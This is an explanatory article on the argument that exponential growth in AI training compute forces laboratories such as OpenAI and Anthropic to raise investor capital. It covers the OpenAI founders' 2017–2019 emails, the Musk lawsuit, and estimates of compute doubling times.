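# Growth in AI training compute as an argument for raising large amounts of capital

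## What is the argument from compute growth to capital?

Since about 2017, leaders of artificial intelligence laboratories have used the argument from compute growth to capital to explain why their organisations need very large sums of money. The argument starts from the observation that the computation used to train the best AI systems doubles every few months. A laboratory that wants to stay among the leaders therefore needs funds that grow at a similar pace, and according to the argument, only investors can provide that much. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. It gave this reasoning when it opened itself to profit-seeking investors in 2019. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. The company included parts of the same reasoning in the papers for its 2026 stock market listing.

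### Training, chips and the frontier

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The computer runs an example, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through the model to get a prediction, and compares the prediction with the right answer. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this across the whole dataset, often many times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so it can be counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

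The compute used to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, can be calculated by hand, as OpenAI did in a 2018 analysis of compute trends. The forward pass for one photograph takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, or 1.5 billion operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 4.5 billion per photograph. The model went through 1.2 million training photographs 90 times, so training took about 5 × 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP). This took five to six days on two graphics chips.

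The largest runs are now about a billion times bigger. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases on AI models and hardware, estimates that the biggest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, is rated at about a million billion operations a second. A day of work at that speed is a petaflop/s-day, the unit in OpenAI's analysis, and comes to about 10^20 FLOP. One chip running at that speed would need almost 16,000 years to train Grok 4, and a hundred thousand would need 58 days if they all ran at full speed throughout. In practice, chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another. OpenAI assumed for its estimates that graphics chips reached about a third of their rated speed, which would stretch the 58 days to nearly six months.

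A laboratory can use fewer chips and train for longer only up to a point, because chips and training methods keep improving during a run. If it commits itself to a very long run, it can finish behind a rival that started later with better tools. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. To train a bigger model, a laboratory can use faster chips, more chips or a longer run. Epoch AI found that, for large models since 2018, chip speed has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year, running time by about 1.5 and the number of chips by about 1.7. Faster chips give a laboratory more computation for its money, as long as their price rises more slowly than their speed, but extra chips and extra weeks add to its costs. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a large Google run in 2016, which used 800 chips, with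 Meta's 2024 run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 chips of a far faster type.

All of this happens before the model has any users. Running the finished model to answer people's questions, called inference, is a separate cost that rises with use and that paying customers can cover as it arises. Training also includes more than the final run that produces the released model, since researchers first try out many ideas at smaller scale, and some of the big runs fail. "There is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed," Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Inference can cost much less than training and research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion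 of that, and training, research and the company's own use of its models for at least $5.93 billion. Somebody has to put up the money for training months or years before it earns anything back. That money is capital, which its owner provides now in exchange for a share of later profits or for repayment with interest.

The "frontier" means the most capable models at a given date and the few laboratories that make them. It moves, so a laboratory that trains the same size of model every year will drop out of it even if its work gets no worse. Researchers who need a rule they can apply to a database often define the frontier by training compute instead. Epoch AI, for example, counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five on that measure when it was released. The two definitions usually pick out similar models, but the difference between capability and compute will matter for one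 of the premises below.

### What a doubling time means

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Savings at a fixed interest rate do this slowly. There are two common ways to state the speed, the yearly growth factor (how many times larger the quantity is after twelve months) and the doubling time (how long it takes to become twice as large), and anyone who reads about AI compute will meet both. They convert easily. If a quantity doubles every T months, then in a year it doubles 12/T times, so the yearly factor is 2 raised to the power 12/T. Solving for T gives

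doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 12 × ln 2 is about 8.32. For a quantity that grows fivefold a year, ln 5 is about 1.61, and 8.32 divided by 1.61 is 5.2 months.

Three doubling times come up often in this subject. OpenAI's analysis found that the training compute of the systems that used the most compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 on. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its November 2026 update, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. It also gives a doubling time of 9 months since 2024 for the combined computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, which covers inference as well as training.

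| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5 times | about 205,000 times |
| 5.2 months | about 5 times | about 3,000 times |
| 9 months | about 2.5 times | about 100 times |

The last column shows why people argue over a month or two in the doubling time. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Suppose a laboratory starts with $10 million of hardware and the cost rises exactly as fast as the compute. With a doubling time of 5.2 months, the hardware for a leading run five years later costs about $30 billion, which a rich company can raise. With 3.4 months it costs about $2 trillion, which is more than anybody can raise and twice OpenAI's figure, in the same analysis, for the world's yearly spending on computer hardware.

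At this growth rate, even rounding changes the result substantially. OpenAI also described its trend as roughly a factor of 10 each year, which is a doubling time of 3.6 months by the formula. Over five years, the rounded figure leads to $1 trillion, half as much as the unrounded one.

### The five premises

Laboratories have made the argument in announcements, blog posts and share prospectuses, usually in a sentence or two and seldom with every step in view. Laid out in full, it runs like this:

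1. The compute in the largest training runs grows exponentially.
2. Chips do not get cheaper fast enough to absorb that growth, so spending on the largest runs grows too.
3. A laboratory that does not keep up loses its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do its work.
4. Gifts and grants cannot supply such sums.
5. Investors can, if the organisation offers them a return.

Therefore the organisation must take a form that attracts investors.

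The fullest version of the argument from a laboratory is in a post in which OpenAI (2024) defended a further change to its structure. The company wrote that it had come to need "far more compute, and therefore far more capital, than we could obtain with donations". OpenAI states premises 1 and 4 explicitly here and implies premise 2 with "therefore". Premise 3 is only in the background. The sentence describes what OpenAI needed "in order to pursue our mission", and the reader has to infer that a smaller laboratory could not have pursued it.

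Premise 1 is the easiest of the five to measure. Anyone with enough information about a model can count its operations, as in the AlexNet example, or estimate them from the number of chips and the length of the training run. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with growth of several hundred thousand times. But the argument is about raising money for future years, so a laboratory also has to forecast growth, and OpenAI said in 2018 that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last.

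Premise 2 can also be measured. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a dollar buys p times as much computing as it did the year before, then spending on the largest runs has to grow by a factor of g/p. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much, spending grows about 3.3 times a year. The premise is false only if p is at least as large as g, because each year's larger run would then cost no more than the last. Chip prices and speeds are fairly well known, but laboratories seldom publish what a particular run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it.

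Premise 3 is partly arithmetic and partly judgement. On the same figures, a laboratory with a flat budget can train somewhat larger models each year because chips get cheaper, but the leaders' runs grow 3.3 times faster than its own, so after three years its largest run is about a thirty-seventh the size of theirs. Whether it has then lost its place at the frontier depends on what "frontier" means. If the frontier is the five largest models by training compute, premise 3 is true by definition and uninformative. If it is the most capable models, premise 3 is an empirical claim, and its truth depends on how closely capability follows compute and how quickly followers can copy leaders.

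Whether an organisation would lose the ability to do its work, the second half of the premise, depends on what that work is. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it planned to pursue this mainly by trying to build AGI itself. For an organisation with that plan, falling far behind could well be fatal. A group that studies how models fail, or one that advises governments, might do its work well without ever training a leading model. Anthropic now states the premise in commercial terms. According to Financial Express, its prospectus states that the company's success depends in large part on its ability to keep developing the most advanced models, and warns that without adequate compute it may be unable to train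 models that stay competitive.

Premise 4 is partly documented and partly a guess. OpenAI raised $137 million in cash donations in its nonprofit years, plus compute credits and discounts from cloud companies. In 2019 it estimated that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build AGI, over seventy times the cash it had raised. Nobody can observe how much donors or governments would have given to a laboratory that asked for billions and planned to remain a charity. The $10 billion was also a judgement, and a low one, since by 2024 the company was saying that it needed more capital than it had imagined.

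Investors have already put up money on this scale, as premise 5 requires. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and lenders have added tens of billions more to buy chips that Anthropic rents. The premise's clause about a return leaves open how large a return investors require, and how much say over the organisation. OpenAI (2019) thought a limited return would be enough, and announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Five years later it reported that investors wanted ordinary shares at the scale it now needed. A laboratory can learn these terms only by negotiating, and they change with the sums involved and with what rival laboratories offer.

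The conclusion that an organisation must raise large amounts of capital also assumes that it will still be able to do its work after taking investors' money. Leaders who raise capital for a mission are betting that investors will not, over time, change the mission. OpenAI wrote safeguards against this into its 2019 paperwork, which told investors that the company's duty to its charter came before their financial stake. Leaders also have to judge whether such safeguards will hold when the next funding round is ten times larger, and OpenAI had to make that judgement again within a few years.

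## Where did the argument come from?

In late 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the engineer Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million to found OpenAI. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, thought that would look hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. In an email quoted in OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), he told them to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The founders worried mostly about hiring, and their emails from the following months are largely about salaries and counter-offers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, wrote to Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive computer clusters "play a less important role", though sixteen months later he was arguing nearly the opposite.

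These emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. The company responded with posts that printed some of its correspondence with him, including *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), which gives its own timeline of the break. The posts contain redactions, and OpenAI chose the emails to show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers put other emails into the court record for their own purposes. A compilation on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, marks the source of each message. It lists OpenAI's posts as the source of the emails in which Sutskever and Brockman make the case for compute, and the court record as the source of the founders' private estimates of what donors might give. The founders wrote all of these emails years before the lawsuit, so they did not invent the argument for use in court.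 But an outsider cannot tell what other reasons for a for-profit company either side left unpublished.

### Sutskever's case for bigger experiments

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of fortnightly updates, which began with compute. He explained that a lab can use extra chips to run many experiments in parallel or to run one big experiment quickly, and he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. For years, extra money did little to speed up big experiments because researchers did not know how to spread a single training run over many machines. Google could run more experiments than a university but not larger ones, so an academic lab could compete with it.

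Then several groups worked out how to combine hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs) and hundreds of ordinary processors in one run. An experiment a hundred times bigger than a single machine could handle now took about the same time. Sutskever concluded that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to ensure compute was not a constraint.

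The 95% figure is Sutskever's impression. He gave no data for it, and he was writing to his main donor about something he wanted bought. The technical change was real, though. A month later, in a longer email titled "The business of building AGI", he cited a Facebook paper in which 256 GPUs trained an image model almost 256 times as fast as one GPU would have.

That email of 12 July comes closest to a full argument. Sutskever observed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He thought that researchers cannot keep the problem in their heads if a run takes longer, and that they use a bigger model if it takes less time. The length of a run is therefore more or less fixed, so its size depends on how many chips a laboratory has and how fast they are. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google's Brain team had around 100,000 and Facebook's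 laboratory 15,000 to 20,000.

He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, though he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI would also have to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020 and secure exclusive access to the best new chips. He wrote that funding needs would rise in step with results, and that funding was the biggest thing outside the founders' control.

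Sutskever did not explain how he arrived at $10 billion, but the sum fits his timetable. He thought it would take at least four years before overnight experiments were large enough to have a chance of producing AGI, and two to four more to find the right algorithm. If hardware spending starts at $12 million and triples each year, the total passes $10 billion in the seventh year.

Chips have improved far more slowly than he assumed. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would make it 10,000 times faster after four. In large training runs since 2018, chip speed has grown about 1.4-fold a year, or roughly fourfold over four years. A laboratory therefore has to buy more chips than planned to reach the same compute, so if the $10 billion depended on his forecast, it was far too low. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved"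 within three years.

By July 2017, he had reason to expect spending to grow exponentially and to think that small laboratories would fall behind. He had not yet said who should pay, and proposed only that they discuss the options.

### Dota 2 and the talks with Musk

OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, by having it compete against itself, beginning with a simplified one-against-one version. The founders saw firsthand that more compute made the program more skilled. Each experiment on the simplified version already used more than a thousand processor cores, and the researchers found that every extra day of training made the program stronger. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

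On 11 August 2017 the program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches. Musk wrote to the other founders that night: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." By OpenAI's account, the next step was a for-profit company, and the founders spent the following six weeks negotiating its terms.

The founders had started discussing OpenAI's legal form a month earlier, and the cost of compute was only part of the reason. They also wanted to own a chip design and feared China and Google. On 13 July, Musk and Brockman discussed a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips, and the conversation turned to OpenAI's structure. According to Brockman's notes, Musk thought that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. A week later, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be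 another reason to change course. Brockman replied by proposing a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit for AI research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some later date.

They fell out over control. Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Musk on 28 August that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the outset, since the data centre alone would cost that much. She thought a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. Musk wanted more than half the shares, initial control and to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he added that his control would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, and that a quarter of the votes was the least he would be comfortable with. He also told jurors under oath in 2026 that his majority was meant to dilute quickly, Bloomberg Government reported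 in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Two days after the September email, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

Sutskever and Brockman turned Musk down on 20 September. They wrote that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. Musk replied within ten minutes that they could do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI says he had already been withholding money during the talks, and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

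### Donors, Tesla or investors

After the for-profit plan fell through, the founders disagreed about how much a nonprofit could raise. Zilis told Musk on 22 September that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions and was unsure about more. He also mentioned a donor called Holden, presumably Holden Karnofsky, whom OpenAI later listed on the nonprofit's board. Holden disliked the for-profit idea and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but he had not promised anything.

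Musk was the most pessimistic. Brockman's diary entry for 6 November 2017 records Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash contributions, and saying that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". In the same entry, Brockman estimated a much smaller need, at most $150 million for 2018, and added that for now more dollars would not make OpenAI move any faster. In late 2017, OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions later on, but a lack of money for compute was not yet holding them back.

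OpenAI spent the winter on fundraising. In January 2018 the founders also considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, in which an organisation sells digital tokens to the public. Members of OpenAI's safety team were worried about the plan, and Musk withdrew his support. On 31 January he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could see only two ways out, which were to greatly expand OpenAI with far larger donations or to greatly expand Tesla's AI work.

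Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, made the case for Tesla that night. He wrote that DeepMind's operating costs were about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and might now be half a billion a year, which Google's parent company could easily afford out of about $20 billion in annual profit. OpenAI could not raise money on that scale. If it kept publishing its research, it might help Google, which could copy any new idea at once and run it on more computers. Karpathy thought a for-profit OpenAI would attract plenty of investment, but that building a product would distract from research and investors might push the company in the wrong direction. He proposed instead that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", with Tesla funding the research by selling self-driving cars and trucks, which he hoped would be ready in two or three years. Musk forwarded this to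 Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right".

Karpathy accepted the argument as far as the claim that donations would fall short, but he proposed getting the money from a rich parent company, Tesla, rather than from investors, as OpenAI later did. He and Musk had an interest in this proposal because Tesla would have gained OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI, Musk offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially, and the team refused because it did not want to work at Tesla.

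Brockman also replied to Musk on the evening of 31 January. He reported that the people he had asked for money had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". He planned custom hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. Even so, he wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, because he believed its duty was to humanity and the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

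Brockman's email is the closest any document from these years comes to testing the premise that gifts cannot supply enough money. It is weak evidence, because he gave no sums, OpenAI blacked out the names in its copy, and people can be expected to put up more when they might get it back with a profit. But he had asked about both gifts and investment, and the answers favored investment even though he still said he preferred gifts.

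Musk left the board in February 2018. By that spring Altman was designing an investment with a limited return, which led to the capped-profit company. On 17 December he told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years "even with aggressive growth", though that estimate may have included money from investors. On 26 December Musk wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

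When Altman sent Musk a draft of the for-profit announcement on 6 March 2019, OpenAI had already published a measurement of the growth in training compute that supported the argument. The draft said that because of "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field", OpenAI had needed to scale much faster than planned, it expected to raise many billions of dollars, and it had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit.

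### How the sums compare

The founders named very different amounts over these years, partly because they were talking about different things.

| When | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | $1 billion | The opening commitment Musk proposed |
| July 2017 | $17–18 million | 5,000 GPUs, bought and run for a year (Sutskever's upper bound) |
| July 2017 | Under $10 billion | All the hardware needed to build AGI (Sutskever) |
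| August 2017 | $200 million to $1 billion | First round for a for-profit company (Zilis) |
| November 2017 | Up to $150 million | OpenAI's needs in 2018 (Brockman) |
| December 2018 | Billions a year | Staying relevant beside Google (Musk) |
| Nonprofit years | $137 million | Cash donations OpenAI received |

Donations could pay for the first of Sutskever's steps, but not for many years at the level Brockman expected for 2018, since all the cash OpenAI raised from donors was less than his upper bound for that year alone. OpenAI never received the $1 billion it had been promised. It says Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

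The cash figure excludes gifts in kind. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million, a discount worth more than everything Musk gave. In return, Microsoft wanted OpenAI to promote its software. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped that requirement within days. So a nonprofit could get compute at a discount from a company that wanted to be associated with it, at least while the sums stayed in the tens of millions.

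If Musk had given 70% of the cash by November 2017, and less than $45 million in all, then the other donors had given less than $20 million by that date. More than $70 million of their money must have come later, after Musk, the largest donor, had stopped paying regularly. That was better than Musk predicted, but still less than one hundredth of the $10 billion. The published documents don't show anyone asking donors for the larger sum, so whether it would have scared them off is a guess.

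### The dispute over motive

Musk sued over the founders' change of course. He says Altman and Brockman used the mission to collect donations and then built a business with the money. OpenAI says that the need for compute was real, that Musk knew about it and agreed to a for-profit company, and that he sued to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, and Fortune (2026) reported that two of the original 26 claims went to a jury in Oakland, California. The claim of breach of charitable trust alleged that OpenAI had violated the purpose for which people gave it money, and the claim of unjust enrichment alleged that its leaders had wrongly profited.

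Brockman's diary became the main exhibit on motive. Musk's filing quoted the entry of 6 November 2017, in which Brockman wrote of himself and Sutskever that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" (his term for a public benefit corporation). He wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie", and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

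OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and an explanation. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, with two more board seats for him and promises from them to stay and not to recruit colleagues. According to OpenAI, the diary shows them deciding against a promise they might not keep, and they never made it. The post also showed that Musk's side had shortened a quotation. His filing quoted him as insisting that OpenAI stay "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", but the notes of the call show him asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a company of that kind.

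The fuller text helps OpenAI more on the charge of lying than on the question of compute. By OpenAI's own account, the entry ends by ranking options, with a public benefit corporation under suitable control first and a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second. A nonprofit with lots of funding would have solved the compute problem, yet they ranked it below the company. Perhaps they doubted that the funding would last. Pay was probably another consideration, since Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost only over compensation, and a company can offer its staff shares.

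There is also evidence that personal gain was a motive. In the letter rejecting Musk's terms, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and called that attitude wrong. At trial, Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about another diary line from 2017, on "making money for us", according to TechCentral.ie. OpenAI did not quote that line in its January post. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion by the time he testified.

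Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He had told Musk in a 2022 message that he owned no OpenAI shares and never had, so the simplest version of the charge of seeking private gain fits him less well than it fits Brockman. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk told the jury he had not opposed a for-profit arm that served the nonprofit and limited investors' profits, but complained that "the for-profit has become the main thing".

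Sutskever was probably the most useful witness on this question. He testified that OpenAI could not build a computer on the scale of the human brain without "a lot of dollars", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He said that seeking donations had "reasonable success" but that the consensus favored a for-profit company. When the judge asked how much the additional computing had helped, he compared the difference to that between an ant and a cat. He had little reason to protect Altman, whom he had wanted to remove as chief executive. But Reuters' *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026) reported that he held shares worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason to defend the company. His testimony also matches what he wrote in 2017, when he had no such stake.

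On 7 March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, asked in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors were aware of its plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back", GeekWire reported. According to *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026), Scott told the court that he still went on to propose that Microsoft invest heavily in the for-profit arm to stay competitive. His doubt was about fairness to donors and has little bearing on whether OpenAI needed the compute. It also applies more naturally to the other donors than to Musk, who had negotiated for control of a for-profit company in autumn 2017.

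Musk's own words are the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that it needed capital. In December 2018 he made the compute argument more strongly than anyone at OpenAI, though by 2026 he had strong reason to call it a pretext. Compute is therefore unlikely to have been merely a cover. But the founders may also have wanted money for themselves, since a laboratory's need for billions does not determine how much of it its founders should own.

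The jury did not have to decide between these accounts because it found on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors had only an advisory role, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Under the verdict form, if jurors found the claims late, they were to skip the questions about a broken trust and unjust gains, so neither they nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

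Musk announced that he would appeal. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge had suggested this would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. He also could not normally appeal at once, since his antitrust claims in the same case were still open. His lawyers asked the judge on 19 May for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* ("AI's lawsuit of the century, to be continued"), a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August, she had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerns a separate case about trade secrets. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle everything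 that remained.

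## How fast has training compute grown?

*AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018 by OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, provided the measurement that supported OpenAI's argument. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold in total. Moore's law, the old pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

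Some older texts give a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first published. AI Impacts, a research group, quoted the original wording a day after publication in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), including an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law. The line of best fit on the original chart doubles every 3.43 months, so OpenAI changed only the rounding of its doubling time.

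### Fifteen systems, two ways of counting

Amodei and Hernandez charted 15 systems, choosing ones that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Eight of the systems classify images, two translate text, one transcribes speech and four play games. The 300,000-fold figure compares AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. The chart also includes OpenAI's own Dota 2 program, whose victory set off the for-profit talks with Musk.

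In "AI and Compute" (2018), OpenAI measured the compute used to train each model rather than the size of the biggest data centre, because it thought compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations when a paper described its model in enough detail. For AlexNet, the count worked through earlier is 4.7 × 10^17 operations, which OpenAI expresses as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

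Where a paper gave too little detail for that, they worked from the hardware. They multiplied the number of chips by each chip's rated speed and by the length of the run, and then by the share of the rated speed that they thought the chips had reached. From their own experience they assumed 33% for graphics chips and 17% for ordinary processors. AlexNet's developers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a rated speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second:

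2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers differ by about 7%, partly because of rounding. The two methods agreed less closely for other systems. For VGG, an image model from 2014, OpenAI got 0.098 by counting and 0.12 from chip time. For a 2016 Google project that searched automatically for good network designs, it got 22 and 31. OpenAI also checked most of its figures with the people who had built the systems.

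The compute estimates for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero could be off by a factor of two or three, but that would change the doubling time only a little. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate were three times too high and the AlexNet estimate three times too low, compute would have grown about 33,000-fold in five years, doubling every 4.0 months. If both errors were reversed, it would have doubled every 2.8 months.

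In November 2019 OpenAI extended the chart back to the perceptron of 1959, an early learning machine. Compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. These older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, because papers of the time often left out how the computers were set up. The researchers suspected that growth sped up around 2012 because technical limits on the size of a run had been lifted and developers had become willing to spend more. Most of the growth after 2012 came from using more chips at once. A typical large run used one to eight graphics chips from 2012 to 2014 and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016.

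### What the 3.4 months depends on

The trend is based on only fifteen points, and the researchers applied their selection rule loosely. DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, used about 0.00003 petaflop/s-days, some 200 times less than AlexNet had used a year earlier. That was hardly a lot of compute for its time, and including such a low point near the start of the chart makes the fitted line steeper.

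The rule also deliberately left out work that used little compute. In an appendix, Amodei and Hernandez listed recent examples, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Training the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero took in the same year. So the trend holds for the experiments that used the most compute, and research in general could use much less.

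AlphaGo Zero is also an awkward end point because it generated its own training data. AlexNet trained on photographs that people had already collected and labelled, whereas AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself, running its network many hundreds of times to choose each move. OpenAI counted all of that computation as training. According to Epoch AI, these simulated games accounted for most of the training compute of AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master.

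The growth estimate depends heavily on how one counts AlphaGo Zero's training compute. OpenAI's figures put it at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times less, and does not explain the change. Perhaps it now leaves out the self-play games and counts only the compute used to adjust the weights. On the lower figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero instead of 300,000-fold, with a doubling time of 5.8 months.

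The fast trend partly holds without AlphaGo Zero. The largest system on the chart that learned from ready-made data is Google's translation model of September 2016, which OpenAI put at 79 petaflop/s-days. From AlexNet to that model, compute doubled about every 3.5 months, almost the same as the headline rate. But OpenAI had calculated the compute for a smaller research version and multiplied it by 32, because the production model had learned from far more data. Without that multiplier, the doubling time is 5.4 months. If the network-design project is the end point instead, it is about 4.1 months. These two-point comparisons are much cruder than a fitted line, but they suggest that growth from 2012 to 2017 was very fast and that nobody could have known the rate to within a month.

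An extreme end point also makes growth in the next few years look stalled. Alex Lyzhov ran into this problem in 2021, when he added seven newer models to OpenAI's data. He found that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the largest run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years before, and argued that growth had stalled.

The 3.4-month doubling trend did not last. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling at that pace after AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached about 2 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Training Grok 4 took nearly 50,000 times less compute.

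### Counting again with more models

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used in the final training runs of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had advanced the state of the art and was notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, which is about a 4.4-fold increase each year. To test how much errors in the data could matter, Sevilla and colleagues resampled the data a thousand times and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two. Nearly all the resulting doubling times fell between 5.0 and 6.2 months.

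They also repeated OpenAI's measurement on their own data. Across their 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, training compute doubled every 3.7 months, with a range from 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's measurement was therefore about right for the period it covered, and the slower rate appears when the period is extended to 2022.

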